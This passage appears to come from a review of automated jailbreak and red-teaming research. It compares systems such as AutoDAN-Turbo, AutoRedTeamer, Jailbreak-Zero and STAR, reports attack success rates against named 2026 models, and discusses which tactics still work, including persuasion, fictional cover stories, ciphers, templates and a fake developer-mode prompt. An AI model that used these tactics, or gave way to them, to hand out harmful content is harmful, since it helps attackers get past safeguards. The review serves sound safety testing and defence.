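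Liu and colleagues also added seven human-designed tactics from academic papers. Adding them at the start raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points, while adding them after the system had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy raised it by 4 to 5 points. These figures leave out one pairing of attacker and target, for which the paper gives two different baselines (73.8% and 83.8%). The late additions probably helped more because the attacker could combine them with strategies it already had. But the result also means that the system had stopped finding new strategies while its library still lacked useful published tactics.

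### AutoRedTeamer: attacks from the research literature

A system can also look up what other people have tried. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one with two agents. The first searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks, rates them for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising attacks. It also combines ideas from several papers into new proposals. It tries each attack on a sample of HarmBench requests and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. The second agent chooses which attacks to apply to each request, using a record of how well each attack and combination has worked.

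The library began with four attacks designed by people: a method that draws sensitive words as ASCII art, a set of human-written jailbreaks, a prompt by an expert known as Pliny the Prompter, and PAIR. On 240 HarmBench requests, the full system succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo. It did worse than AutoDAN-Turbo against GPT-4o, 69% to 76%. It reached 28% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo all scored 5% or less. Pliny's prompt alone scored 14% against Claude, so a human-written attack may account for much of that lead.

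Zhou and colleagues tested the memory and the library separately:

| Version | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | GPT-4o | 69% |
| A model chooses attacks without the memory | GPT-4o | 43% |
| Random choice of attacks | GPT-4o | 12% |
| Full system | Llama 3.1 70B | 82% |
| Only the attacks that the system added | Llama 3.1 70B | 78% |
| Only the four original attacks | Llama 3.1 70B | 75% |

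The memory raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from 43% when a language model chose attacks without a record of past results to 69% with one. This is a fairer comparison than the one with random choice, which had a 12% success rate and is a very weak baseline. PAIR alone succeeded on 53% of requests against GPT-4o, and Pliny's prompt on 37%. Choosing at random may have combined attacks that interfere with each other, for instance by rewriting a prompt in dialect after another attack had turned its key words into pictures.

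The memory seems to have been most useful for finding good combinations of human attacks. The best was Pliny's prompt with the keyboard pictures. When the researchers applied that combination to every request against Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded 83% of the time, about the same as the full system. The system also chose Pliny's prompt and the other human-written jailbreaks more often towards the end of the run than at the start.

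The evidence for the added attacks is weaker. Adding them raised the rate from 75% to 82%, or about 17 more requests out of 240, and some of that increase could be chance. (The full system's figure is 82% in the paper's table but 86% in its text.) The system also took most of the added attacks from papers that people had written, so a test using only those attacks still includes human ideas.

### Jailbreak-Zero: no tactics in the instructions

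*Jailbreak-Zero*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a simpler method. The attacker, Gemma 3 27B, receives the harmful request and an instruction to think of ways around the target's safeguards, with no tactics named. It writes 1,000 prompts for each request without seeing whether any of them worked. The system tests them all on two small open models, which stand in for the target, and sends only the 30 best to the target itself. If any of the 30 works, the request counts as a success.

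On 200 HarmBench requests, this method succeeded 99.5% of the time against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It succeeded only 14% of the time against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 23% with low reasoning. It never succeeded with medium reasoning, because OpenAI's service rejected most of the prompts before the model could answer.

The researchers also repeated the test with PAIR's instructions, which do recommend tactics:

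| Attacker | Instructions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No tactics | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | PAIR's | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | No tactics | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | PAIR's | 80.5% | 33.0% |

This comes close to testing the effect of a strategy list directly, though on target models from 2024. We can learn little from the Gemma results because they had almost no room to improve. Vicuna had plenty of room, but PAIR's instructions changed its results by only three requests out of 200 in one direction and five in the other. Replacing Vicuna with Gemma made a far bigger difference, raising success against Claude by more than 60 points.

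A list could still matter when the attacker has fewer tries, because 1,000 prompts will probably include a good idea even if such ideas are rare. This may be why removing the examples from PAIR's instructions lowered its success rate in Chao and colleagues' tests, where the attacker had far fewer tries. (Neither experiment isolates the list of tactics.)

Writing many prompts at once also worked better than refining a few. When every system used Gemma as the attacker and called it the same number of times, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 92% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 37.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 28% for PAIR. Counting only attacker calls favors Jailbreak-Zero, because it leaves out the ten replies the system collects from the stand-in models for every prompt. But a second comparison, which matched the amount of text processed, gave similar results.

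### Success, variety and realism

*Jailbreak-Zero* also measures the trade-off between an attacker's success rate and the diversity and fidelity of its prompts. In these tests, the attacker received descriptions of 14 categories of harm instead of specific requests, and the target was Llama 3.1 8B. A prompt counted as successful only if all five of the target's replies to it were unsafe. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts. Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble what real users write, not whether they keep the meaning of the original request.

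| Attacker | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid the topic of an earlier success | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, pushed towards the style of real users | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on its successes | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes, with near-duplicates removed | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
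| Trained on varied and realistic successes | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Asking the untrained attacker for more variety or realism lowered its success rate. Training it on its own successes more than doubled the rate but reduced variety and fidelity. When the researchers chose more varied and realistic examples for training, success rate, variety and fidelity all ended up higher than for the untrained attacker. The loss of variety therefore came partly from the choice of training examples, which a developer can change.

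However, diversity here means variety of topics, not tactics. An attacker that asked about 300 different crimes, each time claiming to be writing a novel, would score well on diversity but test only one weakness.

### STAR: mixing tactics inside a model

*STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the AutoDAN-Turbo team, measured the variety of the tactics themselves. It argues that earlier systems settle on a few well-known patterns such as role-play, a problem it calls "strategy collapse". The STAR system looks for new tactics in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model to think of them.

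It starts with 100 strategies written by a language model. For each one, the researchers find a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes the model describe that strategy when they add it to the model's internal activity. They then work out the main directions in which the 100 vectors differ, and combine those directions at random:

*v* = *μ* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Here *v* is the new vector, *μ* is the average of the original vectors, each *c*ᵢ is one of the main directions and each *w*ᵢ is a random weight. The weights tend to be larger for directions in which the original strategies vary more. Adding *v* to the model's activity leads it to describe a strategy that may not be among the original 100. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, turns the description into a prompt.

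The researchers compared the variety of strategies from three sources, using the average distance in meaning between strategies within each set. A larger distance means more variety. Strategies that Qwen3-4B, the model behind STAR, wrote when simply asked scored 0.16, the original set scored 0.35, and STAR's new strategies scored 0.50. The gaps were much smaller on other measures. On the Simpson index, which measures how evenly the strategies spread across clusters, Qwen3-4B's strategies scored 0.868, the original set 0.861, and STAR's new strategies 0.869.

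Variety depended heavily on the size of the starting list. Cutting the list from 100 strategies to 20 lowered the distance score from 0.50 to 0.18, which was barely better than simply asking. But it hardly changed the success rate against Llama 2 7B (77% with 100 strategies and 76% with 20).

*STAR* also tested the same prompt-writing model with strategies from other sources. Averaged over seven targets, the model succeeded 75% of the time with STAR's strategies, 64% with GPT-4 Turbo's and 59% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This suggests that the choice of strategies affects success, but the model had been trained on STAR's strategies, which gave them an advantage.

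### Familiar tactics under new names

Most of the tactics these systems found would fit on a list from 2023. AutoRedTeamer's additions include role-play, appeals to authority, emotional appeals, historical settings, slang and dialect. Zhou and colleagues describe two additions as novel. One turns the request into a puzzle, which is a form of encoding. The other, "Cultural References", uses idioms and metaphors that look harmless. Used alone, it succeeded on 48% of requests, more than some human-designed attacks, but its description sounds like euphemism in a historical or literary setting.

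Jailbreak-Zero's attacker also used fiction without being told to. In a published example, its reasoning is that a direct request would fail and that the request should be presented as research for a story. Claude 3.7 labelled the strategies in a sample of the successful prompts, and its labels include fictional pretext and historical analysis.

The labels in AutoDAN-Turbo's library can be misleading. In one worked example, the system discovers a strategy called "Future Pacing", which the summariser defines as leading the model to imagine a future in which it has already complied. The prompt is simpler than that. In the soup version, the visitor would falsely claim that the chatbot explained the recipe last week and ask it to repeat the explanation. A sample from one of the libraries includes "Prospective Imaginative Engagement", which is also defined in terms of an imagined future, and its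 example uses the same false claim about last week. Counting names would therefore give two discoveries, although both examples use the same tactic and neither definition describes it.

Liu and colleagues checked the AutoDAN-Turbo labels by having five people match 20 prompts to strategy names. The people mostly agreed with the summariser, which is evidence that the names were usually reasonable, but not that the strategies were new or distinct.

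### Why novelty is hard to judge

An attacker model whose instructions list no tactics may still have learned some in training, because its training data probably includes research papers on jailbreaks and forums where people share them. When Gemma proposes a story, it could be using a weakness it found without having seen an example or repeating one from its training data, and the prompt would look the same in both cases.

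The instructions can also suggest tactics without listing them. AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker starts without a strategy, but its instructions ask for original methods of persuasion. The summariser's instructions contain 40 persuasion terms that it may use as labels, which match the 40 techniques in Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy. The paper's opening example of a discovered strategy combines expert endorsement with testimonials from ordinary users, and both are on that list. The system may have found the combination by itself, but "from scratch" is too strong a description.

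*STAR* calls some of its strategies "genuinely new" because they were absent from the 100 that the system started with. But a language model generated those 100, so a strategy could be missing from them and still be well known. The new vectors are also mixtures of directions found in the original ones, so "new combination" is a safer description than "new tactic".

Whether a tactic counts as new also depends on how broad the categories are. Under Damianakis and Psounis's six broad classes, almost nothing is new, because any change of wording or setting already fits one of them. But if every new character or pretext counts as a tactic, an attacker can quickly invent thousands.

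A better test would mix machine-found prompts with published ones and ask people who don't know the source of each prompt to sort them by tactic. If several people agreed that some machine-found prompts fitted no known category, that would be good evidence that the tactics were new. A developer may only need to know whether the open search found weaknesses that the usual list had missed, even if the tactics behind them are old.

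### Choosing between a list and an open search

If a developer tests a chatbot with a human-written list of tactics, and 500 role-play prompts and 500 appeals to authority all fail to get the soup recipe, the developer knows the chatbot resisted both tactics. If an open search fails, the developer can't tell whether the attacker tried an appeal to authority unless someone reads and labels the prompts.

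A list also makes tests easier to repeat. A tester can use the same tactics on the next version of the chatbot and attribute most of the change in results to the new version. A growing library depends on the models involved and on which attempts happened to succeed. AutoDAN-Turbo found 73 strategies with Gemma as the attacker and 56 with Llama 3 70B. Testers can freeze a library and reuse it, as Liu and colleagues did in their final tests, but this turns it into a fixed list written by a machine.

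An open search depends less on what its designers thought of. It can also adapt to one target's weaknesses and find combinations that a person might not try. AutoRedTeamer, for example, combined two human-designed attacks.

The two approaches work well together, since AutoDAN-Turbo gained most from human tactics when it received them after its own search had stalled. A developer could run both a standard list and an open search on every release, then read the prompts for any request that only the open search got the model to answer. If those prompts share a tactic, it belongs on the list for the next release.

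## Which tactics still work on the models of 2026?

Persuasion and freshly written cover stories still get harmful answers from some of the leading models of 2026. Old templates and simple ciphers have almost stopped working on Anthropic's models, although prompts written in advance still work on some competitors' models. The tactics are harder to rank, because judges often disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

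### Four kinds of attack on three Anthropic models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from cybercrime to bad medical advice, and four families of attack:

- Tree search used TAP, with up to three rounds per request.
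- Iterative refinement used PAIR, with up to 12 steps across eight streams.
- For one-shot persuasion, an attacker model rewrote each request using techniques such as an appeal to authority, a role or a hypothetical. It never saw the target's reply.
- Static transformations made six fixed changes: Base64, a character cipher, splitting the request into pieces, adding examples of compliance, a DAN-style role and the format of an encyclopedia article.

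Five models from different companies then judged every apparent success. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
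| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The PAIR figures cover only part of the request set, so the last row gives the best comparison of the three models.

The percentages make static attacks look slightly weaker than they are, because each static prompt counts as an attempt, while a tree search counts as one attempt even though it could send up to 24 prompts if it follows TAP's original design. It is fairer to compare the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. Each request got six static prompts, so the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 cover at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. One persuasive prompt per request succeeded about three times as often.

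Role-play appears in two of the four families. The DAN-style role is a fixed script, while the persuasion attacker can invent a new role for each request. Franco reports the six static transformations together, but even if the DAN-style script produced all 80 successes, it would have worked on only 1% of requests. That is strong evidence that pasting an old script into Opus 4.8 rarely works, but it is little evidence about how well a newly written role would work.

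Franco attributes most of the remaining risk to attackers that adapt to refusals. But about half of tree search's successes against each Fable model came in the first round, when TAP normally has no replies to learn from. Some of tree search's advantage over persuasion therefore probably comes from sending several different prompts, which would help even without feedback.

Each model also had its own weak subjects. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 26.7% of attempts to get help with phishing and ransomware from Opus 4.8, but almost never succeeded on that subject with the Fable models. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. According to Franco, it tends to comply when given a plausible professional purpose, such as studying coercion or writing a violent scene for a novel. Testing these cover stories only on requests for malware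 would have missed most of the weakness.

### Correcting for blank replies

Fable 5 looks much safer than the other two models, partly because it often returned nothing. An empty output can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will score well even if its actual replies are no safer. Franco therefore recalculated the rates using only the attempts that got a reply. For example, tree search succeeded in 393 of 7,826 attempts against Fable 5, a rate of 5.02%. Only about 4,000 of those attempts got a reply, and counting only these raises the rate to 9.74%.

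| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

After the correction, tree search works about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and slightly better on Fable 5.1. Persuasion still succeeds almost 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Franco concludes that resistance to persuasion separates these models.

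The corrected rates are hard to compare because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 didn't answer the clumsiest attacks, the ones it did answer were better disguised, and its corrected rate would look worse than its rate on a shared set of prompts.

A missing answer stops an attacker as effectively as a refusal does, so the uncorrected rate better shows how often an attacker gets help. The corrected rate is more useful to a developer who wants the next version to answer more often, because it gives some idea of what the extra answers might contain.

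### A new attacker for the newest model

Persuasion's success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, the study's most striking result, but the attacker model also changed. An uncensored version of Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some months later, Franco used an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B to attack Fable 5.1. The newer attacker may write more persuasive prompts, which could have raised the success rate even if Fable 5.1 is no easier to persuade than Fable 5.

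Franco gives several reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole increase. The two attackers are similar in size and belong to the same family. Tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer. A stronger attacker should also do better with every method, but the increase was much larger for persuasion than for tree search.

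That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because tree search can recover from a poor first prompt by trying others, while one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the first prompt. Better writing might therefore help persuasion far more. Franco also describes the corrected gap in tree search as exactly zero, although the study's table gives 9.74% and 12.07%. Still, an 18-fold increase is a lot to attribute to the attacker, so Fable 5.1 probably is easier to persuade. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the matter.

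Fable 5 has also changed since the first version of Franco's study came out on 15 June 2026. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Franco's rates for Fable 5 describe the model before that change.

Other systems have also become more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others in a single upgrade. *JevBreak* (2026) tests whether planted text can change a model's answers, not whether a model will give harmful help. The newer version of one system withstood 107 attacks that had broken the older version, but fell to 57 that the older version had withstood. False claims about a text's origin, which resemble appeals to authority, swayed GPT-6 Luna more than any other system in the study.

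### Eight open models and the resilience gap

Role-play did much better in the MLCommons benchmark of October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B. They sent 264 harmful requests to each model in plain form, then applied jailbreaks to the same requests and sent them again. The main measure is the resilience gap:

Resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

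Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65% with jailbreaks, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. This comparison shows how much the jailbreaks added, which Franco's results can't show because none of the four attack families included the plain request.

Averages for the different categories of attack varied widely:

| Type of prompt | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.1% |
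| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override and small changes to the text | 12.0% to 14.9% |

A wrapper or schema puts the request inside a structured container, like the stock sheet a visitor might ask the soup chatbot to fill in. The last row includes the "perturbation" family, where MLCommons puts euphemism. Those attacks produced only slightly more unsafe replies than plain requests did. But the benchmark covers at least one mechanism in each category, not every mechanism, and Maple and colleagues keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the attacks used euphemism.

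The gap also depended on model size, averaging about 21 points for the three smaller models. If all eight models count equally, the other five must have averaged slightly below zero, so the small models account for the entire overall gap. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognised the style of a jailbreak or failed to understand the altered prompt, or that the evaluator may have misread the replies.

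The category results are averages over all eight models, so the 35.7% for role-play could also come largely from the three small ones. Maple and colleagues are withholding the breakdown by model until they can measure its margin of error.

Attacks made the most difference on subjects that models usually refuse. The share of unsafe replies rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass harm. Models already answered about a fifth of plain requests for sexual content unsafely, and that rate fell slightly under attack.

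### How both studies can be right

A DAN-style script almost never worked on Anthropic's models, yet role-play and templates were the most effective category in the MLCommons tests. The results differ partly because the tests targeted different models. Franco describes the Anthropic models as among the most heavily safety-trained ever deployed, while the models in the MLCommons tests include a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

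The attacks differed as well. Developers have had years to train their models against DAN. Maple and colleagues also used published attacks, but they first tried different configurations of each one on three models and kept the configurations that succeeded most often. They also used only requests that had already drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models, which excluded requests that all models refuse.

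The definition of success may also make role-play look more successful in the MLCommons results. For most subjects, a reply counts as unsafe if it gives practical help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. Suppose the soup chatbot, speaking as the grandmother, says that family secrets are silly and everyone should share them, but names no ingredients. A similar reply about a crime would be unsafe under the MLCommons standard because it endorses the act, but a judge looking for harmful information might pass it. A character in a story can easily express such approval, while a cipher gives the model no particular reason to do so.

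FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four leading models gives a better idea of how much the target matters, because every model faced the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, including role-play, stories, false authority, encodings and documents with gaps to complete. They adapted the techniques instead of copying famous prompts because they expected developers to have blocked exact copies. They tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. All the attacks were static, although some added a fixed follow-up message after the model's first reply.

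A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. These are the numbers they found:

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Attacks written in advance therefore still worked very well on two companies' flagship models. Franco's finding that static attacks have almost stopped working holds for the Anthropic models in that study, but it doesn't extend to the whole industry. (A zero in this table doesn't mean that a model gave no harmful answers, because an attack that worked on half the requests would still fall short of 75%.)

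The expert's attacks were more successful partly because they used techniques with a good record. Random combinations often included techniques that added nothing or made an attack worse. Timm and colleagues estimated what each technique contributed, but their ranking identifies the techniques only by number, so we can't tell where role-play or fiction falls.

### When the judge decides the ranking

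Franco's attackers used a fast scorer to decide when they had succeeded, and the panel of five later reviewed the replies the scorer had flagged. The panel rejected 6.2% of the flagged replies when tree search attacked Fable 5.1 and 84.5% when PAIR attacked Opus 4.8. With the fast scorer alone, PAIR would have appeared to jailbreak Opus 4.8 on about half of the requests it tried.

False alarms also end a search early, as they did in TAP's own tests. Judging by the published percentages, the scorer flagged about 2,150 of PAIR's 4,346 searches against Opus 4.8, and the panel confirmed 333 of those. The other 1,800 or so stopped too soon, and some might have gone on to find a real jailbreak, so PAIR's confirmed rate of 7.66% is probably too low.

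The panel can't recover successes that the scorer missed, either. For tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored its own attempts, and the panel accepted 93.8% of those it flagged. The attacker may have been an accurate scorer, or it may have flagged only the most obvious successes, in which case the true rate would be higher than 8.75%.

Even the five judges disagreed. Four of them called between 58% and 67% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for only 20%. Changing the number of votes required can change which model looks weakest:

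| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 comes out safest under every voting rule, but Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as successful. The panel of judges has also changed since the first version of the study. In June, AI4I (2026) reported that, according to three judges, its strongest attack had succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. One of those judges had approved almost everything the scorer flagged. With five judges, the highest rates are 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

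Some replies are hard to judge because they claim to refuse but still give the attacker what they asked for. The soup chatbot might say that it can't share the recipe, then list every ingredient as something it must never mention. Franco read a random sample of replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or with defensive or educational remarks, and most of these then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that reads only the opening would mark them as safe.

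The MLCommons evaluator made more serious errors. On a set of human-labelled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because an evaluator that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would flag that share even if every reply were safe, but the benchmark reports only 11.08% of replies as unsafe for plain requests and 18.65% under attack. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than most. They came from jailbreak attempts on just 15 requests, and one person labelled all but 40 of them.

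Role-play's score of 35.7% is also below the false-alarm rate on the labelled set. If the evaluator raises more false alarms on stories than on ciphers, that could account for part of role-play's lead. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that errors may vary between attacks. They also excluded their one attack in the category "content framing and deception" because they found that the evaluator couldn't handle it properly. Judging by its name, that category may include the kind of harmless-looking pretext that worked on Fable 5.1, so the benchmark may lack a result for fictional framing outside a role-play template.

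(FAR.AI's evaluator leaned the other way. On 600 replies that people had checked, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.)

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge can change the ranking of tactics. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. They then scored the replies in three ways: by searching for phrases of refusal, with a trained classifier, and with a Qwen3 model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. Here are the averages for four of the attacks and the plain requests:

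| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction story with nested layers | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The science-fiction attack ranked last of the eight when scored by the classifier and second when scored by Qwen3. Translation did best on the search for refusal phrases and worst with Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 replies that the scoring had selected for one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

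The number of tries mattered too. On one model, with Qwen3 as the judge, rewording beat fiction 64% to 32% when rewording could use up to 25 replies and fiction only one. When each could use at most five, fiction won 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut rewording from five starting points to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check any of the three judges against independent human labels, and Qwen3 also wrote the persuasion prompts, which could have raised persuasion's score.

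Fiction is difficult to score because a story can sound alarming without containing anything usable, or hide real instructions in dialogue. A reply to a euphemistic prompt may answer the mild question but not the harmful one. None of these studies reports a separate success rate for euphemism. TAP's original instructions recommend it, so it may have contributed to tree search's successes, and repeated rewording is a similar tactic. There is good evidence that a freshly written cover story works better than an old script on Anthropic's models, but the available figures don't show whether fiction works better than euphemism.

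### Are ciphers finished?

Franco concludes that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models, but the ciphers in that test were simple and well known. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues studied 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic, 19 of which used ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and many of their ciphers were far more elaborate than Base64.

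The main experiment measured how much ability a model loses while following a jailbreak, which researchers call the jailbreak tax, rather than how often the jailbreaks worked. A model that has to decode a question and write its answer in code has more chances to make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues put harmless biology questions through each jailbreak and compared the scores with those for the plain questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. The stronger models usually lost less than 10% under role-play and other attacks without a cipher.

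These results help explain the low scores for ciphers elsewhere. Maple and colleagues suspect that some open models gave harmless replies because they did not understand the encoded requests. But Opus 4.8 probably understood the Base64 requests and refused them, since the earlier Opus 4.6 handled ciphers well. Poor decoding also protects models only temporarily, because the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve.

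Zhu and colleagues separately tested the jailbreaks against a classifier that Anthropic had deployed to block dangerous biology, using 25 harmful prompts on three models. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier, which supports Franco's conclusion. But some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time and reduced the model's ability by about a third. Prompts that an automated search had adjusted specifically to fool the classifier got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%.

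The classifier would also let through a refusal or a page of nonsense, so getting past it doesn't prove that an answer is harmful. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a model that resists Base64 will resist an unfamiliar cipher. Like a new cover story, a new cipher may have an advantage because safety training has covered fewer similar prompts.

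## Does a tactic that works on one model work on another?

A tactic that works on one model often works on others, though usually with different wording and a different success rate. Stories and persuasive reasons transfer better than ciphers. Success also depends heavily on the new model, since some models resist nearly every prompt that works on other models, while some are vulnerable to most of them.

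### Prompts, tactics and attackers

Suppose a tester uses a role-play about a grandmother to get a soup recipe out of a restaurant's chatbot, then tries a rival restaurant's chatbot. Sending the same text tests prompt transfer. Writing a new role-play, perhaps with a retired head chef, tests tactic transfer. If the tester has trained an attacker model on the first chatbot, running it against the second tests attacker transfer.

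The results can differ. The rival's developer may have trained its chatbot to refuse that exact grandmother prompt, which would block the prompt but not a new role-play. A trained attacker might get the second recipe by switching to flattery. Then the attacker would transfer even though role-play didn't.

Prompt transfer affects how long stored test prompts stay useful. Tactic transfer affects whether a strategy list written for one model works on another, and attacker transfer affects whether a developer must train a new attacker for each release.

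### The first transfer tests

The early tests measured prompt transfer. Chao and colleagues took the prompts with which PAIR had jailbroken GPT-4 and sent them unchanged to other models. *Tree of Attacks* reports the same kind of test for TAP's successes on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Where the prompts came from | New target | Prompts that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR on GPT-4 | Vicuna | 71% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 65% |
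| PAIR on GPT-4 | Gemini | 44% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | Llama 2 | 2% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | Claude 2 | 0% |
| TAP on GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 34 of 42 (81%) |
| TAP on GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | 6 of 42 (14%) |

The zero for Claude 2 is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems, because PAIR also failed on every request when it attacked Claude 2 directly. If an attacker can't break a model directly, the prompts it wrote against another model will probably fail too, however similar the two models are.

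These percentages also cover only prompts that had already succeeded once. TAP had jailbroken GPT-4 Turbo on 42 of 50 requests, and the transfer test left out the other eight. Those eight were probably harder than average, so 81% likely overstates TAP's success rate on GPT-4o across all 50. If all eight had failed, the rate would be 68%.

Chance can also make a tactic seem to transfer worse than it does. Suppose the grandmother prompt gets the recipe one time in five. A tester happens to succeed on the first try, saves the prompt and sends it once to an exact copy of the same chatbot. The prompt has an 80% chance of failing there, and a failure would look like poor transfer even though the two models are identical.

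The same model can respond very differently to the same jailbreak prompt. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to every jailbreak prompt from every model they tested. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge gave one reply the lowest possible score and another the highest. Because a prompt that worked once can fail on the same model later, a transfer rate should not be judged against 100%. A fairer test would send the saved prompts to the original model again and compare that success rate with the rate on the new model.

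### An old jailbreak on a new DeepSeek model

Jailbreak prompts still transfer between models in 2026, especially between versions of the same model. In May, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every plain request. The researchers then tried a jailbreak prompt shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt uses a fake switch to an unrestricted test mode for developers, and it succeeded 100% of the time without any changes.

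The attack took about 15 minutes of work. Two others, one that makes a false claim of authority and one that inserts text into the model's reply, succeeded 99.6% of the time but took about 45 and 150 minutes, respectively. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the model's safeguards had failed to address a publicly known weakness. They also note that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

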